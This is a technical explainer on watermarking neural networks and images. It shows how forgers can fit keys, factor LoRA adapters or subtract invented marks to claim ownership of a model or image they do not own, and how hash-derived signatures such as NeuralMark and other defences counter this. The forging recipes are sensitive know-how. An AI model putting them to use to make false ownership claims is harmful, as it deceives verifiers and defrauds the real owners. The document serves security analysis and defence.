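Each row of a difference key compares two carrier values, using a 1 and a −1. Reversing the signs swaps the 1 and the −1, which produces another permitted row, so sign reversal works exactly as before. Bob can get larger margins by choosing pairs of values that are far apart, and a carrier vector of 576 values has 165,600 pairs.

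A direct key has a single 1 in each row, so reversing a row's sign would produce a forbidden −1. Bob can instead move the 1 to the position of a positive carrier value for each bit that should be 1, and of a negative value for each bit that should be 0. With w = (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4) and the target 101, the rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) select 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, whose signs give the right bits.

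The verifier could require each row to use a different carrier value, but Bob would usually still have enough values to comply. A typical 256-bit signature has about 128 ones and 128 zeros, and if the 576 values are split roughly evenly between positive and negative, Bob has about 288 of each to choose from.

Bob would find a margin rule slightly harder to satisfy here, because he can't change the size of a carrier value. But embedding with a direct key has already pushed Alice's marked values far from zero. If her signature has 128 ones and 128 zeros, Bob can find the 256 largest values, ignoring signs, and reorder them to produce any string with the same number of ones and the same margins as hers. The restriction makes his task easier in that respect, since her mark supplies the large values he needs.

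### Choosing the evidence before or after seeing the weights

The chance of a full match by coincidence, 2^−256, assumes that the claimant fixed the key and signature before seeing the model and that the model has no connection with them. Each row is then as likely to fall on one side of w as on the other, independently of the other rows, so the 256 bits behave like coin tosses. Near matches are almost as unlikely. By the formula that Yao and colleagues use for their pass mark, the chance of matching at least 226 bits is about 2^−126. (They put it below 2^−128, which is true from 227 bits upwards.)

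If the claimant chooses the key after seeing the weights, the probability of a full match is 1. For any nonzero carrier vector and any signature, a matching key exists, and Bob can construct it row by row. The verifier may see exactly the same kind of matrix whether the claimant chose the key before or after seeing the weights. The key's value as evidence depends on that timing, which the decoder's output does not show.

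Testing the key on other networks doesn't reveal the order either. *RIGA* (2019), another proposal for marking weights, requires non-trivial ownership, meaning that a given key should return a given message from a random network only about as often as expected by chance. This rules out a universal key that someone could use to claim every network. Bob's key meets the requirement because he fitted it to one carrier vector, so about half the bits it returned from an unrelated network would be wrong. *RIGA* treats forgery as a separate problem and relies on timestamps on the keys to address it.

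An honest owner can also use Bob's calculation. *FreeMark* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a watermark that leaves the network unchanged. The owner of a finished network picks a 512-bit signature and uses gradient descent to find a key for it. The decoder uses a layer's average outputs on selected training images instead of the layer's weights, but it again multiplies by a matrix and applies a threshold. In tests on five image classifiers, the correct keys recovered all 512 bits, including after fine-tuning and light pruning. On separately trained networks, between 47% and 52% of the bits were wrong.

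These are good results for a mark that nobody embedded, so robustness and low false-match rates are weak evidence of who owns a network. The *FreeMark* experiments also tested 200 forged key pairs on each network, which got 40% to 60% of the bits wrong, but those forgeries were random numbers. A forger who ran the owner's algorithm on the same network would have had a key as good as the owner's. The two can be told apart in this scheme because the owner deposits the keys with a trusted third party.

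The same freedom exists in schemes that don't use the weights. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) identify language models by asking them 192 questions with two possible answers each. A secret seed determines which answer counts as 0 and which as 1, and an error-correcting code turns the 192 bits into a 64-bit name for the owner. For an unrelated model, they calculate a false-match probability of about 2 × 10^−33, assuming that the owner chose the name and seed in advance. Without that assumption, a claimant could question any model first and then choose the labels so that its answers decode to his own name. Swapping the two labels on a question has the same effect as reversing the signs in a row of Bob's key.

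Hong and colleagues point out that stronger error correction can't help, because a claimant who labels the answers afterwards never produces an error. They propose that the owner deposit a dated hash, a short digest of the name and seed, before releasing the model. This also prevents the owner from later searching for a seed that happens to fit somebody else's model. Yao and colleagues address the row-by-row shortcut by computing the signature from the entire key with a hash function, so that changing one row changes bits throughout the signature.

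## Which other weight watermarks can be forged

Later designs changed where the bits sit in a network and how a verifier reads them, mostly to help the owner's mark survive. *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes such schemes with one recipe. The owner generates a key and trains the network to lower a watermark loss, which depends on the weights, the key and the signature. The verifier later looks for the signature that makes this loss smallest. To embed a signature, the owner's optimiser must be able to calculate how the loss changes with the weights. If an optimiser can also calculate how the loss changes with the key, and the verifier accepts any key, Bob can run the 2019 attack. Whether he can forge a signature therefore depends on what each scheme lets a claimant choose.

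### Designs that keep a free projection

*DeepSigns* (Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) moved the watermark from the weights to the activations, the numbers that a layer produces when the network processes an input. Li and colleagues, in their 2021 survey, call such a watermark dynamic because it appears only when the network runs. To read it, the verifier feeds in about 1% of the training data, using images from one or more classes that the owner selected, and averages a chosen layer's activations for each class. The verifier then multiplies each average by a secret matrix of random numbers and applies a threshold, as in the 2017 scheme.

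The claimant supplies the images, the matrix and the signature. With one class, the average replaces the carrier vector w, and Bob proceeds as before, except that he first has to run the network on some images. He doesn't need Alice's training images, because the verifier can't tell which images the network was trained on and Bob can fit his matrix to the averages his own images produce.

The forgery takes a little more algebra with several classes, because they all share one matrix. Suppose two classes have the averages (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.2), and Bob wants a 1 from the first and a 0 from the second. He draws the random column (1, 1, −0.5), which gives 0.4 and 0.3, so both bits read 1. Reversing the column's signs would turn both into 0, so he instead adds (0, −2, 1), which leaves the first value alone and lowers the second by 0.4. The new column, (1, −1, 0.5), gives 0.4 and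 −0.1, so the bits read 1 and 0.

In general, Bob has to solve one linear equation per class for each column. Two of the three networks that Darvish Rouhani and colleagues tested have 512 activations in the marked layer and ten classes, so he can choose 512 numbers per column to satisfy at most ten equations. A solution exists for any signature unless some of the class averages are linear combinations of the others.

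Their paper considers only accidental false claims. They argue that two honest owners are very unlikely to end up with the same watermark, since they would need the same starting weights, matrix, signature and images. For dishonest users, they test fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting, all of which change the network. The *FreeMark* experiments described above, which fitted keys to averaged activations in finished networks, are better evidence on forgery, although they were meant to help owners.

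Li, Zhao and colleagues kept the 2017 projection but made the reading more tolerant of damage. The verifier reads the signature 100 times, adding different random noise each time, and takes a majority vote on every bit. The noise goes into the network's weights or, in a version that also works for other kinds of watermark, into the key. This is meant to recover bits that an attacker has pushed just past the threshold. They estimate that protecting a 1,024-bit identity against any change that lowers accuracy by up to 3% takes a signature of about 3,600 bits with a single reading, but only about 1,800 with noise in the key and a vote.

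Voting doesn't hinder a forger. The noise is as likely to raise a projected value as to lower it, so the majority usually agrees with the noise-free reading. Bob only has to keep his projected values away from the threshold. If a value is half the noise's standard deviation from the threshold, a single reading is right 69% of the time, and the chance that 100 readings fail to produce a correct majority is below 1 in 10,000.

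In the general formula that Li, Zhao and colleagues use, the key also includes a bias, a number that the verifier adds to each projected value before applying the threshold. If claimants can choose the bias, Bob can leave the random matrix untouched and set each bit with a single large positive or negative number. Requiring everyone to take the matrix from a public random-number generator would then not prevent this forgery unless the rule also covered the biases.

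Li, Zhao and colleagues mention forgery only in their introduction, where they cite a proof that pseudorandomness and a chain of linked trigger inputs protect against it. That defence applies to watermarks that rely on trigger inputs, and a matrix key has no such chain.

### Quantised projections and neural decoders

Spread-transform dither modulation, a method borrowed from image watermarking, replaces the single threshold with short intervals that alternately represent 0 and 1. The decoder still multiplies the carrier vector by a row of the key, but it reads the bit from the interval that contains the result. An owner only has to move each result into the nearest interval for the desired bit, so the mark changes the weights less and is harder to notice.

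The short distances also help a forger. Take the carrier vector w = (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4) from the previous section and intervals 0.25 wide, where 0.25 to 0.5 reads as 1 and 0.5 to 0.75 reads as 0. Bob's random row (1, 1, 1, 1) has a projected value of 0.6, which reads as 0, but he wants a 1. The middle of the nearest interval that reads as 1 is 0.375. Using the margin formula, he subtracts 0.225/0.30 = 0.75 times w from the row, which gives (0.775, 1.15, 0.925, 0.7) and a projected value of exactly 0.375. He never has to move a projected value by more than the width of one interval.

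Yao and colleagues state that dither modulation can't effectively resist forging, but they leave it out of their experiments, so the argument that it can be forged is only algebraic. The scheme's narrow intervals also make both genuine and forged marks fragile, because every value lies within half an interval of a threshold. In tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues, an owner protecting a 1,024-bit identity against changes that reduce accuracy by up to 2% needed about 2,100 bits with the 2017 scheme, while even 8,192 bits weren't enough with dither modulation.

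*RIGA* uses a small neural network as the decoder, which extracts the message from the marked weights. The owner trains the decoder together with the protected network. *RIGA* also uses adversarial training to make the mark harder to detect. The projection is no longer linear from end to end, so Bob can't simply reverse the signs in a row.

A forger can forge a message if claimants supply their own decoder. He builds a decoder with random weights, runs the stolen weights through every layer except the last, and records the output. The last layer multiplies this output by a matrix and applies a threshold, so he can use the output as a new carrier vector and fit the matrix row by row to produce the message.

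The forger's decoder might also return his message from other people's networks, which would break *RIGA*'s rule against universal keys. To avoid this, he would also train it to output random messages for a few unrelated networks. This takes more work than forging a 2017 key but doesn't change the stolen weights. *RIGA* needs its timestamps because this kind of forgery is possible. If a verifier made everyone use the same decoder, the forger couldn't train his own.

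### Reading bits without a key

Liu, Weng and Zhu (2021), in *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks with Greedy Residuals*, dropped the key. Their decoder divides a layer's weights into one group per bit, keeps the few weights with the largest absolute values in each group, and reads the bit from the sign of their average. If a group contains 0.5, −0.1 and −0.7 and the decoder keeps two weights, the average of 0.5 and −0.7 is −0.1, which is negative, so the bit is 0. Liu and colleagues argue that an adversary can hardly produce a counterfeit because the verifier uses no outside data except the signature.

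Yao and colleagues compared this design with the 2017 scheme and the voting scheme on ResNet-18. They attacked the 2017 and voting schemes by learning a key. Greedy residuals has no key to learn, so they checked ten random signatures against the network.

| Scheme | What the forger fitted | Counterfeit detected, CIFAR-10 | Counterfeit detected, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 scheme | The key | 100% | 100% |
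| Noise and voting | The key | 100% | 100% |
| Greedy residuals | Nothing | 50.70% | 52.85% |

Guessing produces a rate near 50% because the network returns one fixed string, and each bit of a random signature has an even chance of agreeing with it. With 256 bits, the expected number of matches is 128, and a typical guess lands about 8 bits (3 percentage points) above or below that. An average over ten guesses should be within a point or so of 50%. The 52.85% is a little high by that standard, but far below the 88.28% that Yao and colleagues require for a pass.

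Bob could try other layers, or other numbers of weights to keep, if the verifier lets him choose. Each choice gives him one more string to compare with the signature he wants. A million choices would raise his chance of passing from about 2^−126 to about 2^−106, which is still negligible.

But these guesses come from a much weaker attacker than the one in the other two rows, who fits a key to the actual weights. An attacker who knows the rule for greedy residuals can run it on the stolen network, read off Alice's string and submit it as his own, which would score 100%. To stop him, the verifier has to demand a string that belongs to a particular person, such as one that spells out a name or carries a digital signature. The missing key then becomes a real obstacle, since Bob can't make the unchanged network return his name.

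The same feature makes the mark easy to overwrite. With secret random keys, two signatures depend on different combinations of the weights, and a network can often hold both. With greedy residuals, everyone reads the same averages, so a new signature has to reverse the sign of about half of them. Yao and colleagues trained a second signature into marked networks while fine-tuning them from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, with 10 to 100 times the original embedding strength. The networks then carried the attacker's signature, and the detection rate of the owner's mark fell to between 47% and 49%, about the level expected by chance. The rate for the 2017 scheme was at least 92%.

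### Training a new signature into the network

Chen and colleagues used training to forge a signature of their choice in three of these schemes. Their 2023 attack on passports adds a small trainable block to the network, made of two fully connected layers and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The block gives the optimiser more ways to change the sign of numbers that would otherwise rarely cross zero.

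The attack on the other watermarks placed such a block next to the marked part of the network. For greedy residuals and DeepSigns, the block replaced a normalisation layer, which rescales the numbers passing through. For the 2017 scheme, it was added after the marked layer. The new signature was chosen in advance, and only the block and the marked parameters were trained, using 10% of the training data.

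| Scheme | Network and images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | New signature detected | Bits that differ from the owner's signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy residuals | ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 54.98% | 54.37% | 100% | 49.22% |
| DeepSigns | Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 91.30% | 91.15% | 100% | 37.5% |
| 2017 scheme | Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 90.11% | 89.77% | 100% | 45.31% |

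The new signatures were read back without errors, and the networks lost at most 0.61 percentage points of accuracy. Chen and colleagues call this an ambiguity attack, but it has more in common with overwriting. Unlike computing a key for frozen weights, it changes the model and needs images and training time. Uchida and colleagues had already marked finished networks by fine-tuning in 2017. The new findings are that a tenth of the data is enough and that the approach also works on greedy residuals and DeepSigns.

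The difference matters in a dispute because Alice's own file passes Bob's test after the 2019 attack, but only the altered copy is known to pass after this one. Alice may therefore be able to produce a file that carries her mark and not his. With greedy residuals she certainly can, because her file returns only one string. Bob could reply that his copy is the original and that she retrained it to make hers. A half-point gap in accuracy wouldn't show which is the original, but Bob would have to explain the extra block in his copy.

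Chen and colleagues suggest that moving watermarks from weights to activations might help against their attack, if the activations have statistics unique to each signature. But their attack on DeepSigns, which already stores its bits in activations, succeeded. Any benefit would therefore have to come from the unique statistics, and they don't propose a way to produce them.

### A hidden matrix in language-model adapters

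Most people who fine-tune a large language model use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A. Only B and A need training, and people share them as small files called adapters. *SEAL* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 100,000 public adapters and proposes a watermark for them.

The owner places a fixed secret matrix C between the adapter's two trained matrices, B and A, so that the adapter adds BCA to the original weights. A second secret matrix, C_p, replaces C in some training batches, so B and A learn to work with both. After training, the owner factors C as C₁C₂ and publishes B′ = BC₁ and A′ = C₂A. The public file looks like any other adapter, and the owner keeps B, A, C and C_p private.

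In pruning tests, the mark remained detectable until Oh and colleagues had set 99.9% of the adapter's weights to zero. An owner who has B and A can recover C from the public file by undoing the two outer multiplications.

Bob can get the same result with a matrix of his own. He chooses any invertible matrix C̃, which could even encode his company's logo, and sets Ã = A′ and B̃ = B′C̃⁻¹. Then

B̃C̃Ã = B′C̃⁻¹C̃A′ = B′A′.

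If the forger submits B̃ and Ã as his private matrices, the verifier recovers C̃ from the unchanged adapter. Oh and colleagues describe a similar forgery themselves, and advise that owners use extraction only to check a suspicious file privately, not to settle disputes.

The proposed test for disputes uses two secret matrices, C_a and C_b, which the claimant submits along with B and A. The verifier first checks that BC_aA equals the public product B′A′, then runs the model on a task, once with C_a and once with C_b. The verifier accepts the claim if the gap between the two scores is no larger than the owner's own gap, which was 0.3 percentage points on the language model Gemma-2B, 0.5 on Llama-2-7B and 3.7 on Mistral-7B.

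Bob's factorisation gives him C_a, but Oh and colleagues argue that he can't get a working C_b without retraining the adapter. They prove that if B̃ and Ã have full rank, meaning that neither contains redundant columns or rows, two different matrices placed between them can't both give the product B′A′. The algebra is correct, but the test requires only similar scores, not equal products. The formal definition even assumes that the two products differ, as they do for the owner's own pair.

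As written, the test accepts a trivial forgery. Bob can set C_b = 1.001 × C_a, which makes the adapter's contribution 0.1% stronger. The products differ slightly, and the task score should hardly change. He needs no training data or retraining.

The verifier could require C_a and C_b to look very different, but an experiment in the *SEAL* paper also suggests a way around that. Any adapter of rank 32 is a sum of 32 simple pieces, which a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, sorts by size. Oh and colleagues discarded the smaller pieces of a Gemma-2B adapter, keeping 31 at first and eventually only one, and report that the task score did not change.

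Bob could therefore choose B̃ and Ã so that each diagonal position of the middle matrix controls one piece. His C_a would have a 1 in all 32 positions, and his C_b would have a 1 only for the few largest pieces and zeros elsewhere. He could disguise this pattern by multiplying the matrices by random invertible matrices that cancel out in the full product. The experiment covers one model, and other adapters may need more of their pieces, but Bob can check this on a public benchmark before he makes his claim.

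To test forgery, Oh and colleagues gradually replaced the owner's C_p with an adversary's matrix while keeping the owner's private B and A. The score fell past the limit once the adversary's share exceeded 60%, and they conclude that a counterfeit must be more than 60% similar to C_p. But by their mixing formula, the matrix at that point contains only 40% of C_p, so the test is more lenient than they say. The test also doesn't apply to a forger who builds his own B̃ and Ã and never tries to imitate C_p.

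They add that an attacker can't tell a marked adapter from an ordinary one, so he must first guess that the owner used SEAL. This conflicts with their threat model, which assumes that the attacker knows the scheme and lacks only the secret matrices. Bob doesn't need to guess anyway, because he can factorise any adapter, marked or not. He only has to know which test the verifier will apply to his claim.

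Finally, they argue that even if Bob's matrices passed, Alice's would still pass too, so she would keep her claim. But the verifier would then have two valid claims to the same adapter.

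## The same attack on image watermarks

Researchers found the same deadlock in image watermarking in the 1990s, and Fan and colleagues took the name of their 2019 attack from that work. Craver, Memon and colleagues described the problem in *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?* (1997) and extended their analysis in *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques* (1998). They concluded that without a standard for making and checking watermarks, anyone could claim any watermarked image.

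### Subtracting a mark that nobody added

Suppose Alice has an image I. She adds a mark W_A, a faint pattern of random-looking numbers, publishes the result P = I + W_A, and keeps I to herself. (The popular spread-spectrum method adds the numbers to the image's frequency components instead of its pixels, but the arithmetic is the same.) To check an image for a mark, the verifier subtracts the claimant's original, multiplies each number in the difference by the corresponding number in the claimant's mark, and adds up the products. A large total means the mark is present, and a total near zero means it is absent.

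Bob has only the published image. He invents a mark W_B, subtracts it from P, and presents the remainder F = P − W_B as his original. The mark is faint, so F looks just like P. Four pixels are enough to show what happens:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's original, I | 100 | 120 | 90 | 110 |
| Alice's mark, W_A | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Published image, P | 102 | 118 | 92 | 108 |
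| Bob's mark, W_B | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Bob's supposed original, F | 100 | 116 | 94 | 110 |

According to *Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks* (Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith, 2003), most procedures for settling such a dispute begin by looking for both marks in the published image. Here P − I is exactly Alice's mark, which gives a total of 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16, and P − F is exactly Bob's mark, which also gives 16.

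The verifier then checks each original for the other person's mark. If Bob made his original from Alice's published image, it should contain her mark, and it does. F − I = (0, −4, 4, 0), and multiplying by W_A gives 0 + 8 + 8 + 0 = 16. But I − F = (0, 4, −4, 0), and multiplying by W_B also gives 16, so Bob's mark seems to be in Alice's original, which she never published and Bob has never seen. By the verifier's reasoning, Alice could just as well have made her original from his.

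For marks of any length, the total for Bob's mark in Alice's original is

(I − F)·W_B = |W_B|² − W_A·W_B.

The last term is zero in this example, and for long random patterns it is small compared with |W_B|². The robustness of the watermark also helps Bob. Alice's original differs only slightly from the published image, so a detector that tolerates damage still finds Bob's mark in it.

The attack would fail if the thief added a mark instead of subtracting one. If Bob released P + W_B and named P as his original, Alice's mark would be in his original, but his would be missing from hers, because I − P = −W_A, and multiplying that by W_B gives 0. Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja (1998), in *Digital Image Watermarking*, therefore require an owner to have both a mark that nobody can erase and a copy of the image in which nobody can demonstrate any mark but hers. Bob's subtraction leaves Alice without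 such a copy.

### Deriving the mark from the original

Bob chose his mark first and worked backwards to an original. To prevent this, Craver and colleagues proposed that every claimant derive the mark from the original. Alice computes a hash of her original with a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. She uses the hash as the seed, or starting value, for a generator that produces her mark. In a dispute, she gives the original to the verifier, who recomputes the mark from it and ignores any other mark she offers.

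Bob's task is now circular, because his original has to equal P − W_B and W_B has to come from the hash of that same original. If he presents (100, 116, 94, 110) again, the hash of those numbers leads to an unrelated mark, perhaps (−2, 2, 2, −2). The verifier multiplies P − F = (2, 2, −2, −2) by that mark, entry by entry, and gets a total of −4 + 4 − 4 + 4 = 0. If Bob changes a pixel to improve the total, the hash changes, and so does the whole mark. To start from a mark he likes, he would have to find an image with a particular hash, which a one-way function prevents.

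Some designs by other researchers feed the owner's name and a secret key into the function along with the image, and one encrypts the image with the cipher DES to get the bits of the mark. Craver and colleagues believed that some of their own designs would withstand even the more sophisticated attacks in their 1998 paper, but *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works* (Adelsbach and Sadeghi, 2003) points out that they didn't prove it.

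### Trying candidates until one passes

Bob can run the function forwards as often as he likes, so he doesn't need to reverse it. In the procedure Adelsbach and colleagues describe, he picks an original, a name and a key, computes the mark they produce, and checks whether the detector finds that mark in the published image. If it doesn't, he picks again. He can use the published image with a few invisible changes as the original, and each new change gives him a new mark to try.

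Each attempt succeeds with a probability equal to the detector's false-positive rate, the chance that it reports a mark nobody embedded. Every detector that compares a total with a threshold has a false-positive rate. Owners have a reason to accept a fairly high rate, because a lower threshold lets their marks survive more damage. With four pixels and marks made of +2s and −2s, there are 16 possible marks, so about one candidate in 16 would match perfectly by luck.

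*On the Possibility of Non-invertible Watermarking Schemes* (Li and Chang, 2004) cites 2^−10, or 1 in 1,024, as a rate that makes the attack possible. Bob can test candidate marks in private and bring only the one that worked, so he can exploit a rate that seems low enough for an honest dispute, in which each side brings one mark. He needs 1,024 attempts on average, with an even chance of success after about 710 and a 99% chance after about 4,700. At a thousand attempts per second, he would usually finish within a few seconds. At a rate of 2^−40, the same computer would need 35 years on average, and at 2^−80, about 38 trillion years. Strengthening the hash would not change these figures, because Bob does not attack the hash.

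Ramkumar and Akansu broke one of the designs by Craver and colleagues in this way in 1999. Their improved version also required that the mark not correlate with the original, a condition meant to exclude accidental matches. Adelsbach and Sadeghi regard this as a heuristic and prefer timestamps. Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith require a trusted third party's digital signature in every mark, so that Bob can't produce any valid candidate by himself.

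### A proof for rare false positives

Li and Chang showed that a watermark can resist forgery without outside help, provided false positives are rare enough. By 2003, this had looked impossible.

In their scheme, Alice picks a secret seed of m bits, and a cryptographically secure generator stretches it into a mark W of n values, each +1 or −1. No efficient program can distinguish the generator's output from truly random values. Alice publishes I + kW, with k = 1/100. The verifier doesn't need her original. He multiplies the disputed image by W position by position, adds up the products, and accepts the claim if the total is at least n/200, half of what an intact mark gives on average. The claimant must also produce the seed.

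Li and Chang set the seed length m to √n. For an image of 10,000 values, the seed has 100 bits, so at most 2^100 of the 2^10,000 possible patterns are valid marks.

Their proof shows that a successful forger could be used to test for randomness. Suppose Bob had an efficient program that could often find a valid seed for a marked image. To test whether a pattern of +1s and −1s came from the generator or from coin tosses, someone could add it to a random image and run Bob's program on the result. If the pattern came from the generator, the image would contain a valid mark, and the program would often find a seed. If it came from coin tosses, there would almost certainly be no valid seed to find. Bob's program would therefore distinguish the generator's output from true randomness, which contradicts the assumption that the generator is secure. The generator Li and Chang chose is secure as long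 as nobody can factor large numbers efficiently.

The argument works only if an image with a random pattern hardly ever contains a valid mark by accident. Li and Chang model the image as n independent draws from the standard normal distribution. For a mark that nobody embedded, the total then has a standard deviation of about √n, which puts the threshold √n/200 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that one particular mark passes is at most about e^(−n/80,000). There are up to 2^√n valid marks, so the chance that any of them passes is at most

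2^√n × e^(−n/80,000).

This bound goes to zero as n grows, because n eventually outgrows √n, but it falls below 1 only when √n exceeds 80,000 × ln 2, or about 55,452. The mark therefore has to be longer than 3.07 billion values, which Kang, Shi and Huang (2006) also calculated in *Achieving non-ambiguity of quantization based watermarking*. A square image of that size would be 55,452 pixels wide.

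On a picture of one million pixels, Li and Chang's settings give no protection. The threshold is only five standard deviations above the mean, so about one seed in 3.5 million passes by accident, and Bob can find one by trial and error. At ten million pixels, the chance per seed is below 2^−180, so guessing is impractical. Most of the 3.07 billion pixels are therefore needed only for the proof, which requires that no accidental mark exist, even one that Bob could never find. Li and Chang suspected that their scheme would stay secure with much longer seeds, though their proof can't cover them.

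Later work brought the numbers down. Li and Memon (2007), in *Practical Security of Non-Invertiblewatermarking Schemes*, adopted a slightly weaker definition of security that allows exact calculations for real parameters. Kang, Shi and Huang built a scheme with a mark of just 1,024 values, using a detector based on quantisation. In *Non-ambiguity of blind watermarking* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2009), the condition is

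n ≥ 1.39 m/a²,

where a is the detection threshold divided by n. Li and Chang's threshold corresponds to a = 1/200, so a 128-bit seed would need about 7.1 million values. If the detector instead reads +1s and −1s and requires 75% of them to match, a is 0.5, and about 712 values are enough.

Li and Chang's mark has no connection with the original image, although many researchers had thought one was essential. Bob fails because he can choose only a short seed, and practically no seed fits the image by chance.

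### Checking a random selection of marks

Owners can also make accidental matches rarer by embedding several marks. Sencar and Memon proposed this in *Combatting ambiguity attacks via selective detection of embedded watermarks* (2007). The owner generates the marks with a family of one-way functions, and the verifier checks a random selection of the marks.

If each mark has a false-positive rate of 2^−10 and the verifier requires eight independent marks, the combined rate is 2^−80. The random selection also makes Bob unlikely to pass with a partial success. Suppose the scheme uses 20 marks, and Bob has found a candidate in which 10 of them are detectable. If the verifier picks 5 at random and requires all of them, Bob passes only 1.6% of the time, and he can't repeat the draw in private until he passes.

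The figure of 2^−80 overstates the gain, because all the marks must share the small amount of distortion that viewers won't notice. Each mark must therefore be fainter than a single mark would be, and fainter marks are harder to tell from chance. With distortion kept within a limit, Sencar and Memon still calculated a lower false-positive rate for their scheme than for a single mark. *A new approach to countering ambiguity attacks* (Sencar, Li and Memon, 2007) adapts an earlier security proof to calculate how much protection the scheme gives with typical parameters.

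### What is different about a network

Alice's network usually has no unmarked original, because she embeds the signature during training. Even if she adds a signature to a finished network, the 2017 test never uses the unmarked version. So Bob doesn't have to invent an original, and the verifier can't compare Alice's original with Bob's. Alice also usually can't use the 1997 remedy as it stands, because she has no original to hash.

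Image detectors that work without the original image are a closer parallel. Ratakonda and colleagues report that Craver and colleagues also defeated one of these by choosing a mark that the image already contained. Bob does much the same when he fits a key to a carrier vector.

An attacker has far more freedom with a network than with an image. Ratakonda and colleagues warned against giving claimants "flexible parameters". If everyone has to use the same generator, a claimant can choose only the seed, and an attacker has almost no chance of finding a seed that works. Under the 2017 network scheme, the claimant supplies the layer, the signature and the entire key.

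A low false-positive rate therefore doesn't protect a network the way it protects an image. The 2017 scheme's rate of 2^−256 is far lower than the image researchers needed, but it applies only to keys chosen in advance, and Bob fits his key row by row.

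## Deriving the signature from the key with a hash function

Bob's forgery works because he can pick a signature and then build a key to match it. A verifier can prevent this by requiring the signature b to equal H(X), where X is the key and H is a cryptographic hash function. Bob can still invent a key, but the key determines every bit of his signature. Craver and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for images, where it failed because accidental matches were too common. A network can hold enough bits to make such matches extremely rare.

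### Why correcting a row no longer helps

The *SHA-3 Standard* (2015), from the US standards agency NIST, includes SHAKE256, a hash function whose output, or digest, can be any length. The 256 refers to its security level, not its output length, so signatures can be longer or shorter than 256 bits. Like the hashes proposed for images, SHAKE256 is fast to compute but infeasible to reverse. Changing one bit of the input flips about half of the digest's bits, and the only way to learn which ones is to run the function again.

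In the earlier example with w = (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4), Bob drew three random rows that read as 110. He wanted 101, so he reversed the signs of the second and third rows. Under the new rule, suppose the hash of his original key is 101. Reversing the two rows makes the key read as 101, but it also changes the key, and the new hash might be 011, which differs in the first two bits. If he reverses those rows, the hash changes again. Each new key has a 1 in 8 chance of matching its own hash, whether he corrects rows or draws the whole key at random.

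Yao and colleagues attribute this protection to the hash disrupting the gradients that an optimiser would follow. That explains why the 2019 procedure fails, but not why sign reversal, which uses no gradients, fails too. Both methods need the target signature to stay fixed while Bob adjusts his key, and under the hash rule every adjustment changes the signature.

The rule is easy for Alice to follow. She draws her key, hashes it to get the signature, and trains the network to embed that signature. With a random key, this signature is as easy to embed as any other. She can no longer choose a signature that spells her name, but she can add her name to the input of the hash. She also has to store the key exactly, because even a rounding error in one entry would give a different signature.

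### How NeuralMark works

The scheme that Yao and colleagues built around this rule is called NeuralMark. It also uses the signature to decide which weights will hold it. The owner proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random key X and compute the signature b with SHAKE256.
2. List the weights of one layer, write the signature repeatedly alongside the list, and keep only the weights that fall next to a 1.
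3. Repeat the selection on the weights that remain, for four rounds in total. (For the language model GPT-2, they used ten.)
4. Average neighbouring groups of the selected weights to get the carrier vector w.
5. Train the network with the task loss plus the 2017 penalty for wrong bits.

The verifier hashes the submitted key, repeats the selection and averaging on the disputed network, and reads the bits with the linear projection decoder. The verifier accepts the claim if enough of these bits match the signature and the signature equals the hash of the key.

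Their example has 16 weights and two four-bit signatures. Alice's signature, 1010, selects weights 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 in the first round, then 1, 5, 9 and 13 in the second. Bob's signature, 0110, selects 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14 and 15, then 3, 6, 11 and 14. They share four weights after one round and none after two. For random signatures, the overlap usually shrinks more slowly. Each round should roughly halve the share of Alice's weights that Bob's signature also selects, leaving about 6% after four rounds.

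Yao and colleagues recovered every bit of the NeuralMark watermark in all 13 network designs they tested. Accuracy on the image tasks fell by at most 1.26 percentage points. Training took about 7% longer than without a watermark, compared with 3% longer for the 2017 scheme.

### What the selection adds

The hash protects against forging, and the selection of weights against overwriting. If Alice's and Bob's signatures occupy mostly different weights, Bob can embed his strongly without disturbing hers.

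Yao and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 by training a second signature into the marked layer while retraining the network from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. They varied the attacker's embedding strength, λ, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

| Attacker's λ | Learning rate | Accuracy of the NeuralMark network | Alice's signature detected, NeuralMark | Alice's signature detected, 2017 scheme |
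|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 93.65% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 93.09% | 100% | 53.90% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 91.76% | 99.60% | 73.04% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 91.58% | 92.18% | 62.10% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 75.2% | 50.78% | 47.26% |

Alice's NeuralMark signature survived even when the attacker embedded his own at 1,000 times the original strength. He could erase hers only with a learning rate that also ruined the classifier. More rounds of selection don't always help, because each round leaves fewer weights to average. At a learning rate of 0.01, the detection rate was 92.18% with four rounds, 94.92% with six and 89.84% with eight.

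The averaging step protects against pruning and ordinary fine-tuning. When Yao and colleagues set 80% of the layer's weights to zero, the detection rate was 99.21% with averaging and 69.92% without it.

Selection can also allow a new kind of forgery if the claimant is free to choose the weights. Yao and colleagues give an example with the weights 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and −0.1. Bob submits a key whose rows each extract a single selected weight, and its hash happens to be 01. He then claims that his secret selection consists of −0.2 and 0.5, whose signs give 01, so the hash is correct and both bits match.

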